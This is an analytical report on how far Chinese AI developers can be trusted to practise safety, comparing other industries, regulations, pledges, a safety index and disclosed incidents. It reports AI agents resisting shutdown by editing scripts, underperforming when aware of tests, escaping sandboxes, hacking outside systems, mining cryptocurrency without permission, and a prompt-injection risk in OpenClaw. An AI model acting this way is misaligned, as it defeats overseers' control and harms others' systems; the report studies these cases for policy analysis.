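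Democracies don't reliably avoid the same failures either. A gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the Fukushima nuclear accident happened in Japan. An analyst who blames China's political system would have to show that China did worse than other countries did when they had similar incomes, and a list of Chinese disasters isn't enough to show that.

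The later history of Colville's environmental example weakens his case. After Beijing launched an air pollution plan in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong put growth first, as he would expect, by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This lasted until the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local officials. Satellite measurements, which local officials could not alter, suggest that fine-particle pollution over China fell by about 40% in roughly a decade.

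Ding and Li, whose study of Chinese nuclear power supplied several of the figures on reactors earlier, offer an explanation for the industry's good record that does not depend on the central government. It runs in steps:

- An accident at one nuclear plant damages the reputation of them all. After Fukushima, Germany closed reactors that had no connection with Japan.
- Every operator therefore has a selfish reason to care about the worst one, even if it is in a rival country.
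- WANO, the operators' international association, gives the stronger ones a way to act on that interest by reviewing and advising the weaker.
- Chinese operators improve because of this help, though their political system has not changed.

The explanation applies only if the public blames the whole industry for one firm's accident and an international association can reach the weakest firms.

The first condition failed in dairy. After the melamine scandal, Chinese parents bought so much foreign formula that in 2013 Hong Kong limited departing travellers to about two tins each. Foreign dairies gained from the scandal, so they had little reason to help Chinese ones. Aviation fits the theory better. Yasuda says Boeing, Airbus and a consortium of airlines helped make Chinese aviation safer. A crash in China would have hurt the aircraft maker's reputation whichever airline was flying.

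Ding and Li acknowledge that they could not interview Chinese practitioners. This is a serious gap, because their theory depends on what happened inside plants after reviewers left. A new fleet, imported reactor designs or the State Council's caution could also explain why Chinese operators' indicators improved. WANO's confidential reports might show which explanation is right. The evidence also comes from only one industry, which is a small sample for a general theory.

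Ding and Li could be right without refuting Drexel and Kelley. If Chinese reactors are safe because foreign operators helped, an industry without such help might behave much as Drexel and Kelley fear. The forecast for AI would then depend on whether China's AI industry has that kind of help.

### How AI compares

| | Food | Drugs | Nuclear power | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
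| Number of firms | Millions of farms, many tiny processors | Thousands | A handful | Dozens | About a dozen well-known developers, and rising |
| Visibility of harm | Often slow and hard to trace | Easily mistaken for illness | Large releases cross borders, small events stay inside | Crashes are public | Bad answers are public, internal incidents may not be |
| Foreign leverage | Mostly over exporters | Mostly over exporters | Strong (designs, fuel, WANO) | Strong (aircraft makers) | Some (chips, customers abroad) |
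| State ownership | Low | Mixed | Almost total | High | Low |
| Age of the technology | Old | Old | About 70 years | About a century | A few years |

The number of firms is the most encouraging factor for AI, since a regulator can know a dozen companies far better than 200 million farms. But the number is growing. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa compares the newcomers to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all deciding to build large language models from scratch. Companies from gaming or food delivery may have little experience with AI's risks.

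Ownership is a reason to expect China to handle AI differently from nuclear power. State companies own almost all of China's reactors, and the Party can appoint and remove the heads of those companies. Beijing was able to stop their building programme within days of the Fukushima earthquake. The leading AI developers are mostly private and need investors' money. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, in a round backed by Tencent, another AI developer. Such large investors may press for faster releases. They may also fear a scandal, but the record of Chinese food and drug companies suggests that this fear alone does not make a firm careful.

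Foreign leverage over Chinese AI is poorly suited to improving safety practice. Washington can restrict the chips that Chinese developers buy, and Drexel recommended such limits to keep the most dangerous capabilities out of reach. Such restrictions may slow a careless developer but don't teach it to work more safely. Foreign customers could demand evidence of safety, as drug buyers do, but anyone can download an open-weight model without asking the developer for anything.

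The age of the industry may matter most. By the time China built up its aviation and nuclear fleets, there were decades of accidents to learn from, and Chinese operators could adopt the rules others had developed in response. Nobody has an equivalent body of tested practice for frontier AI, so even the best foreign methods a Chinese developer could copy are unfinished.

The comparison can't show which of these features explain the industries' different safety records. Nuclear power and aviation have few firms, high state ownership and strong foreign involvement, while food has none of these. With so few industries and so many differences between them, an analyst who credits state ownership and one who credits foreign involvement can both explain the whole table. AI has some features from each group, so the two analysts will make different forecasts.

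### Does AI have a WANO?

Ding and Li name the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, only as a potential counterpart. The forum's *Membership* lists those four companies plus Amazon and Meta, all American. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and a September 2026 copy of the forum's news list shows no new members since. The forum later released a method for rating how dangerous it is when users get around a model's safeguards, in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, and published supporting statements from five companies, none of them Chinese.

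The forum's rules do not exclude Chinese companies by nationality. A member must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly accept that these models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluations and help fund the forum for at least three years.

These requirements are sensible for a group of careful companies, but they make the forum a poor match for WANO. WANO admits even the worst nuclear operators, and Ding and Li's mechanism depends on reaching them. The forum admits only companies that can already show a record of safety work, so a careless developer, in China or elsewhere, would get no advice from it. Membership would still be a useful sign that a Chinese firm was careful.

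The Frontier Model Forum's work is also different. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists four workstreams, on biology, cyber risks, AI security and safety frameworks, none of which involves one company's staff inspecting another's laboratory. Members have had an agreement to share information on flaws and threats since March 2025, but *FMF Information Sharing* describes it as an agreement among member firms.

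OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been using the forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The dispute is over distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from someone else's. Toner (2026), in Senate testimony, described Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for this purpose. Companies in such a dispute are unlikely to exchange safety engineers soon.

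Soviet and American operators both joined WANO when it began, so hostility between governments does not rule out such an exchange. But a power company in Ohio did not compete for customers with one in Ukraine, so it lost little by helping. Chinese and American AI developers sell to the same customers, and an American developer that helped a Chinese rival improve its safety could lose a cautious bank's business to it.

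It is also unclear whether AI meets the condition of shared reputation. If a Chinese model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, customers might move to American models, as parents moved to foreign milk. If an AI system caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, governments might restrict every developer. Companies have a motive to help the weakest developer beforehand only if they expect the second outcome.

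Governments are building separate institutions. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. *China pitches free AI for the developing world as the G7 debates* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's top diplomat was calling for a global body while the G7 discussed "trusted partner" access to American models. A body of governments would in any case resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency more than WANO, because companies' engineers would not review each other.

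AI currently has no counterpart to WANO. If Ding and Li are right about why Chinese reactors are safe, the nuclear record is a weaker reason for optimism about Chinese AI than it seems.

### What starting estimate the record supports

"Likeliest in China" is a comparison, and it depends on how much dangerous work each country does as well as how carefully it does it:

expected accidents = number of risky tests and releases × chance of an accident in each

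Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese developers run 25 risky projects with a 2% chance of an accident in each, and American developers run 100 with a 1% chance. On average, the American projects would produce one accident and the Chinese projects half of one, even though each Chinese project is twice as likely to have an accident. Drexel and Kelley concede that America's leading role exposes it to damaging failures. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual industry report, describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also says that during one of OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, an AI agent broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

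That accident shows that accidents of this kind can happen without an authoritarian government or a weak press. We can't conclude from it that American laboratories are more careless than Chinese ones, because a Chinese developer might have had a similar accident and kept quiet.

If an analyst knows nothing else about a Chinese AI developer, the record in other industries supports a starting estimate somewhat below 50% that it has good safety practice. Suppose the chance is 70% for a firm in an industry like nuclear power or aviation, and 20% for a firm in one like food or drugs. If AI is equally similar to both groups, the estimate is 45%. If food and drugs get three-quarters of the weight, it is about 33%. A starting estimate of 10% would make sense only if the analyst expected AI developers to be more careless than food or drug companies, and nothing in the comparison suggests that.

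A little evidence makes the difference between those starting points unimportant. After two independent signs of good practice with a likelihood ratio of 4 each, the 33% estimate rises to about 89% and the 45% estimate to about 93%. Two equally strong signs of bad practice would lower them to about 3% and 5%. Evidence about a particular developer, where outsiders can get it, is far more useful than arguing over which industry AI resembles.

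The record deserves more weight when predicting disclosure, because officials and companies delayed bad news both in industries that did well and in those that did badly. An analyst might reasonably assume that a Chinese developer would make public only one in five serious internal incidents. A year without news would then be 1.25 times as likely if there had been no such incident as if there had been one, so silence should barely change the analyst's estimate of whether one occurred.

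## Rules, standards and safety commitments for Chinese AI developers

The rules a Chinese AI developer must obey and the promises it has made are the easiest evidence to collect about it. In the drug and milk cases, rules and promises were informative only if a careless firm could fail to meet them and someone would notice. Chinese AI rules come close to that standard on banned content but are much further from it on frontier risks, which are catastrophic harms that the most advanced models might make possible, such as engineered diseases or loss of control (an AI system escaping human direction).

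### What developers have to do

The CAC's registration and security assessment are based on its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued in 2023. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that these requirements apply to any generative AI service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Before launch, a provider has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

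The Measures cover only services offered to the public in China. A developer that uses a model only internally does not have to register it, however capable it is. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about loss of control, because a company can use a model for months before releasing it.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video with a label people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. Outsiders can check compliance by generating a picture and inspecting the file. But the rule is meant to stop fakes and rumours, and a company could follow it fully without ever testing whether its model helps hackers.

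Incident reporting is much harder to check. A provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Another CAC rule, in force since November 2025, gives most network operators four hours to report larger cybersecurity incidents to the provincial internet regulator. Officials may keep these reports private, so an outsider cannot tell whether a year with no public reports had few incidents or many that companies duly reported. In September 2025, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued a voluntary guide that sorts AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks, and that the October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for AI developers.

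Penalties for breaking binding rules can include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service, removal from app stores and prison, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. But the index found no binding national rule in China, as of mid-2026, that explicitly addressed frontier risks.

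### What the pre-launch tests measure

Companies preparing for the CAC's assessment use GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard from April 2025. It is officially a recommendation, but the Future of Life Institute calls it a de facto benchmark because regulators refer to it when they judge compliance with the Measures.

The standard contains 31 risk categories in five groups. Eight concern content that violates core socialist values, including calls to overthrow the state, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copying protected work, seven concern the rights of individuals, and two concern the accuracy and reliability of specialised services.

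An earlier version, which TC260 published in February 2024, gave exact pass marks. The developer had to write at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them at random and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those drawn. In separate tests, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, which included questions about China's political system and history. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.

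The question bank needed at least 50 questions for each category in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others:

(8 + 9) × 50 + (5 + 7 + 2) × 20 = 1,130 questions

The core socialist values group accounted for 400 of these, or 35%. That overstates the share of political censorship, because the group also includes material that most governments restrict. The developer chose how to distribute the other 870 questions.

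A developer could pass despite one serious weakness. If its bank of 2,000 questions had only 20 for each of the five commercial categories, a model that failed all 100 of those and nothing else would score about 95%, well above the pass mark.

None of the 31 categories is devoted to helping someone make a pathogen, breaking into computer networks or resisting human control. A tester might file a question about explosives under terrorism, but the standard does not require a systematic search for dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* observed that the final version, like the drafts, focused on current harms. Passing the assessment is therefore fair evidence that a developer controls what its chatbot tells the Chinese public. It has a likelihood ratio near 1 as evidence that the developer looks for dangerous capabilities, because developers must pass it to launch whether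 or not they look for them.

Zhang and colleagues see more promise in the system, arguing that regulators have shown they are willing to set numerical thresholds and require testing before release, and could extend both to catastrophic risks. Existing law would make this easier than starting from nothing, but the tests would be much harder to run than current ones. Clerical staff can grade 1,000 answers in a few days, whereas finding out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack takes specialists who know how to draw out its best performance.

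### What the CAC punishes

According to the CAC, 302 generative AI services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. China has only about a dozen well-known frontier developers, so most of the registered services came from other companies. The CAC publishes the names of the services it registers, but not how many it rejects or why. We therefore can't calculate a pass rate or see whether the CAC has refused something a powerful firm wanted, which was the sign that worked best in the drug, food and nuclear cases.

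The CAC's best-known enforcement against AI looks like a campaign. In April 2025 it announced a three-month drive against the abuse of AI. By June it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, the removal of more than 960,000 pieces of illegal content and penalties for about 3,700 accounts. Targets of the first phase included unregistered services, apps that "undress" people in photographs, and missing labels. The second phase targeted rumours, pornography, impersonation and harm to children.

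Like most crackdowns, the drive had a deadline and a list of targets. The 3,500 products were mostly small apps, mini-programs and chatbots built on other companies' models. Local offices also act outside campaigns. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing ordered an AI writing website to stop generating text for 15 days because it had produced banned content.

These cases show that the CAC can find small offenders and shut them down, which gives large developers good reason to obey the content rules too. They provide almost no evidence on whether Moonshot AI or DeepSeek tests a model for hacking ability before release. A case where the CAC held back a leading developer's model over a dangerous capability would be far more informative, particularly if the developer had objected.

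### A framework in three versions

Frontier risks appear mainly in TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee released *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to implement the government's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal, so it was meant for foreign readers from the start. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares the three versions in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The first concentrated on risks in the technology and its uses. The second, in 2025, added wider effects, such as those on employment and ethics. The third, in September 2026, pays more attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

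Loss of control became more prominent in later versions of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the second version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The preface to version 3.0 (2026) describes AI as beginning to improve itself and calls for vigilance about whether its development could exceed human foresight and control. One of the framework's five governing principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times.

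The third version is also quite specific about how control might fail. TC260 lists the possibility that a model will take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. It gives examples that it attributes to industry reports:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
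- Some showed evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognised they were in a test, and then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety tests and people's ability to interrupt a model. The examples do not identify any model or company. An admission that a Chinese model had behaved this way would have been stronger evidence of candour, for the same reason that the looser raw milk standard was informative.

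The text also calls innovation and development the "first task" and preventing risk the starting point and the goal. Of the 48 pages in the Chinese version, about two give safety guidance for model developers and about nine set out a framework for managing the risks of agents.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 drafted the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, with help from the CAC's technical centre. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not hurried to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence. Wen says regulators may treat the third version as a benchmark even though it is not mandatory.

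Of the four steps from adopting a text to changing practice, China has taken only the first on loss of control. Publishing the text also took little effort and was well timed, because Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month and discussed AI there. A government with no plans to regulate the risk might have published the same words. The framework is better evidence of what Chinese regulators know than of what they plan to do. Dairy inspectors did not list melamine as a hazard before 2008. AI regulators already list loss of control, but their standard for pre-launch tests does not yet cover it.

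China's rules for AI developers may change. Concordia AI reported that legislative plans in 2025 suggested no rush to pass a general AI law. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. A useful check on any new law or standard will be whether it requires developers to test for a dangerous capability and defines what result counts as failing.

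### Seoul and the Chinese pledge

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. None of the three Chinese signatories, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, had done so by late 2025. Z.ai still had no public framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. 01.AI has moved away from training very large models, so its lack of a framework matters less.

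Chinese firms are not alone in missing the deadline. The French developer Mistral also signed in Seoul and had no framework in June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI published one, but the index's reviewers thought its thresholds were effectively non-binding.

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed China's own industry pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. According to Zhang and colleagues, the companies promised to assess safety before release, keep testing afterwards, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. The July 2025 update added a promise to "strengthen the assessment of risks" from misuse in frontier fields, and five more companies signed.

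The Chinese pledge has more Chinese signatories and covers more of a developer's work, but the Seoul pledge is the better test because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. Under the Chinese pledge, a change as small as one additional meeting might count as "strengthening" an assessment. One of the index's reviewers dismissed the Chinese commitments as "generic".

CAICT, the state think tank that leads the effort, could make the Chinese pledge more informative by publishing results for each signatory, including those that did badly. Signing would then be risky for a careless firm. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), a Chinese technology site's account of the July launch, says CAICT planned to follow up with the signatories through disclosure and testing. A report that praised every company would add little, because CAICT's president is also secretary-general of the alliance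 that wrote the original pledge.

### New bodies and stronger words

Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris in February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that they presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its creation pivotal for governing frontier AI in China, but expect it to face substantial challenges at home. The association has no legal power to stop a model release, but its members include people officials consult, so it may be better placed to influence future rules than to judge current practice.

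TC260's new working group on AI safety is closer to the people who write rules. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, TC260 has published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 security threats and suggests a response to each. The report concentrates on operational problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Producing this much detail takes skill and staff time, so the report is decent evidence of growing regulatory capacity. The evidence would be stronger if TC260 turned the suggestions into a standard and a product failed to meet it.

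Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. The department is also responsible for data, so even a large staff could consist mainly of people who protect user records. ByteDance can also afford such a department whether or not it intends to follow its advice. An outsider would learn more by finding out whether the department's head can delay a launch and has ever done so. Z.ai's delayed release of a model is more informative in this respect than the creation of a new department.

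The strongest statements on AI risk have come from the top of the Communist Party. In July 2026 Xi spoke publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, his first known mention of it, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project. The contributors were not sure that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by this as foreign safety researchers do. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, whose work on the second framework appears above, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to a post on the forum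 LessWrong.

Other official sources suggest less concern. When American AI leaders proposed slowing frontier development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", SCSP reported. A state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, was probably right that the government had raised AI safety for discussion but had not made up its mind.

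The Party's statements matter more than an American senator's might, because lower officials take their priorities from them. But Party statements on air pollution did not change much by themselves, and local governments disabled monitors until central inspection teams arrived. Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* essay make it more likely that China will regulate loss of control, but they are weak evidence of what engineers at a particular developer do before a release.

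### Scoring the developers

The Future of Life Institute tries to compare the developers directly in its July 2026 index, which covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew, and the institute averaged the grades on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a D 1.0. The panel included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

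| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

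Small differences in this table are not meaningful. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a C- to a C, the company's overall score would rise by 0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6, or 0.01. That equals the difference between Z.ai and Alibaba. The gap between the Chinese developers and the American leaders is much too large to explain that way. Nationality does not explain the bottom of the table, since an American company and a French one scored below Z.ai and Alibaba.

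The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. That indicator is a better measure of agreement with the institute than of how carefully a company develops AI, but it is only one of 37.

The main objection is that the index largely scores disclosure. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing can get the same grade as a company that tests nothing. DeepSeek got an F for risk assessment, although Zhang and colleagues cite a report that it had evaluated its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results. The institute concedes that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

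The grades fit the objection. On current harms, where reviewers could rely heavily on public tests of the models, Z.ai got a C- and Google DeepMind got a C. On risk assessment, where reviewers depended on what each company disclosed, Z.ai got an F and Google DeepMind got a C+. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers trained their models to behave well in ordinary conversation and seldom tested for dangerous abilities, which is what one would expect from the CAC's rules.

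Defenders of the index reply that a silent company could have reduced the doubt about its practice by answering the survey, as Z.ai did. Reviewers found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. Defenders also argue that publication is part of good practice, because outside experts can find mistakes only in work they can see. Chinese law doesn't seem to prevent publication. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework of July 2025 has "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. If a state laboratory can publish thresholds for biological and cyber risks, a private company probably could too.

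The institute also tried to account for the Chinese system by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law and standards for each domain. The reviewers attributed much of the credit they did give the three Chinese companies to regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership. If only practice matters, it makes no difference whether a company tests its models out of conscience or because the law requires it. But the credit is hard to justify where the reviewers inferred practice from rules, since China has had many rules that firms did not follow.

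A lack of reports can raise a company's grade as well as lower it. Some reviewers noted in favour of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral that they had no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. The press is less likely to report such retaliation in China than in France, so a lack of reports should count for less in China.

A missing safety framework is probably weaker evidence against a Chinese developer than against one working where publication is normal. Suppose, with invented figures, that where publication is normal, 70% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones publish a framework. The likelihood ratio for not publishing is then 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. In China, where a company answers mainly to the CAC and few rivals publish, the figures might be 30% and 10%, which gives a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. An analyst who began with a 33% estimate of good practice would lower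 it to 16% in the first case and 28% in the second. A published framework would be nearly as good evidence of careful practice in China as elsewhere, with a ratio of 3 compared with 3.5.

Since January 2026 a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so publishing one is no longer evidence that an American developer is more careful than the law requires. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require such frameworks too. If the CAC did so, a Chinese developer that published no framework would be breaking the rules, and analysts could treat the omission as a much worse sign than it is now.

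## Incidents and release decisions at Chinese AI developers

Incidents and product releases are evidence of what a developer has done, beyond what its safety framework promises. Analysts could learn something from China's nuclear record because national authorities rate events on a shared scale and anyone can count reactor-years. Frontier AI has no such scale or count, and it is often unclear whose model caused a harm.

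### Counting AI incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. TC260's voluntary guide classifies incidents differently, so Chinese and OECD counts would not measure the same thing.

A case from the summer of 2026 shows why the definition matters. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that a Moonshot model escaped a closed test environment in Britain and reached the internet because somebody had misconfigured the environment. The escape did no direct harm, so under the OECD's definitions it was a hazard rather than an incident. The OECD's title names the Chinese model, but the faulty environment was in Britain, so anyone counting incidents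 by developer would have to decide whether to attribute the escape to Moonshot.

Comparing incident counts also requires knowing how much the agents were used. The risk from AI agents depends on how many hours they work and what they can access, and developers seldom publish either. Suppose one developer has 6 incidents in 3 million hours of agent work and another has 1 incident in 100,000 hours. The first has six times as many incidents, but its rate is 2 per million hours, a fifth of the second's 10 per million. For an open-weight model, even the developer doesn't know the total hours, because copies run on other people's computers.

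It can also be hard to trace harm to a model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* mentions that researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. An agent usually combines one company's model with another's software and a user's instructions, and the user may have altered the model first. Investigators may also be unable to examine the attacker's computer, whereas those investigating the Tianshui poisoning could test the food in one kitchen.

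### What the government hears and what the public hears

The CAC's four-hour rule for cybersecurity incidents applies only above certain thresholds, including a leak of a million people's personal data and a direct loss of 5 million yuan. After dealing with an incident, the operator has 30 days to send the authorities an analysis of its causes. These analyses could give the CAC useful lessons, but only about events that have already done damage, much as Yasuda's food officials acted only on known harm. A model that escaped a test and harmed nobody would probably fall below every threshold.

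Chinese agencies do publish warnings. In early 2026 people in China rushed to install OpenClaw, an Austrian developer's open-source agent program. Concordia AI reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged risky versions on 5 February. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, and the Ministry of State Security issued a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The agencies acted within weeks and reached a large audience. But they were warning about a foreign-made program, which is easier than announcing an accident at a Chinese company such as Alibaba. CAICT has published test results for Chinese models without naming them.

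Lawsuits may not reveal much more. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that China's top court holds a provider of generative AI software liable for harm only if it was also at fault. A plaintiff therefore needs to know what the developer did or failed to do, and most of that information is in the developer's own files. But a developer that keeps good test records can use them in its defence, which gives it a reason to test.

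### Three disclosures

In January 2025, the week DeepSeek became world-famous, the American cloud-security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open one of DeepSeek's databases without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek secured it soon after Wiz got in touch, and the public learned of the exposure from Wiz.

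The open database is good evidence that DeepSeek's security was careless while the company was growing very fast, but weak evidence about whether it tests its models for dangerous abilities, because different people do that work. It also does not distinguish Chinese firms from American ones, since in 2023 Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data. The method is still valuable because Wiz, like the hospitals in Xi'an that tested the Tianshui children, did not need the cooperation of the organisation it was checking.

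ROME is an agent that a team linked to Alibaba trained to carry out software tasks. *Let It Flow*, the team's late-2025 paper on the training, reported that during training the agent had connected to an outside computer without permission and diverted processing power to mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to do either. Staff suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder before they matched the firewall's alerts to the agent's actions.

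Outsiders would almost certainly not have found this on their own. The team's controls had been too loose to prevent the activity, but somebody was monitoring the servers, investigated the alerts and chose to publish. Before a firm can disclose an incident, it must have one, detect it and decide to tell people:

probability of a disclosure = chance of an incident × chance of detecting it × chance of publishing it

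Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer has a 30% chance of an incident like this, detects 80% of them and publishes half of those it detects, so its chance of disclosing one is 12%. A careless developer might have a 60% chance of an incident but detect only 30% and publish 10% of those, so its chance of disclosing one is 1.8%. Disclosure would then be evidence of good practice, because the careful developer is nearly 7 times as likely to disclose an incident, even though the careless one is twice as likely to have one. This ratio depends mostly on the careless developer's reluctance to publish. If it published 30% of what it detected, perhaps because a strange incident attracts readers to a paper, the ratio would fall to about 2.

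Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive in the third case. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, written for the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) reports an account from the Shanghai startup MiniMax. MiniMax said that its new M4 model linked several software flaws during testing to escape its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure, and that the company then strengthened its defences. It said this while launching M4, alongside statements that the model had broken published encryption schemes and found serious flaws in widely used software, so the escape helped to advertise the model. The admission still has some value, because a company that wanted only to boast could have left out the attack on its own systems.

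### Longer lists in the West

*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article reposted by ChinaTechNews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside systems. Chinese developers have announced fewer such cases, but American firms may report a larger share of their incidents, which is also why France's list of reactor events is long. The American firms may also have run many more agents, which would lower their incident rate per hour of agent work.

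However, a long list of incidents does not clear a firm. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company, and an analyst should count that against OpenAI's test environment regardless of what happened at Chinese developers. But the analyst should not compare OpenAI's incident total with that of Chinese developers, because the Chinese total is unknown.

Analysts can avoid part of the problem by asking who announced each known incident first, which doesn't require estimating agent hours. Outsiders first disclosed DeepSeek's exposed database and the Kimi K3 escape, while the ROME team and MiniMax announced their own incidents. A firm that regularly announces incidents before others find them probably has both monitoring and some willingness to admit mistakes. But this test works best where many outsiders are looking, since a Chinese firm could announce every known incident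 first simply because nobody else could have found them.

### Two weeks in August

Release decisions are easier to date and check than incidents. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. It said the model had become unexpectedly good at hacking. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

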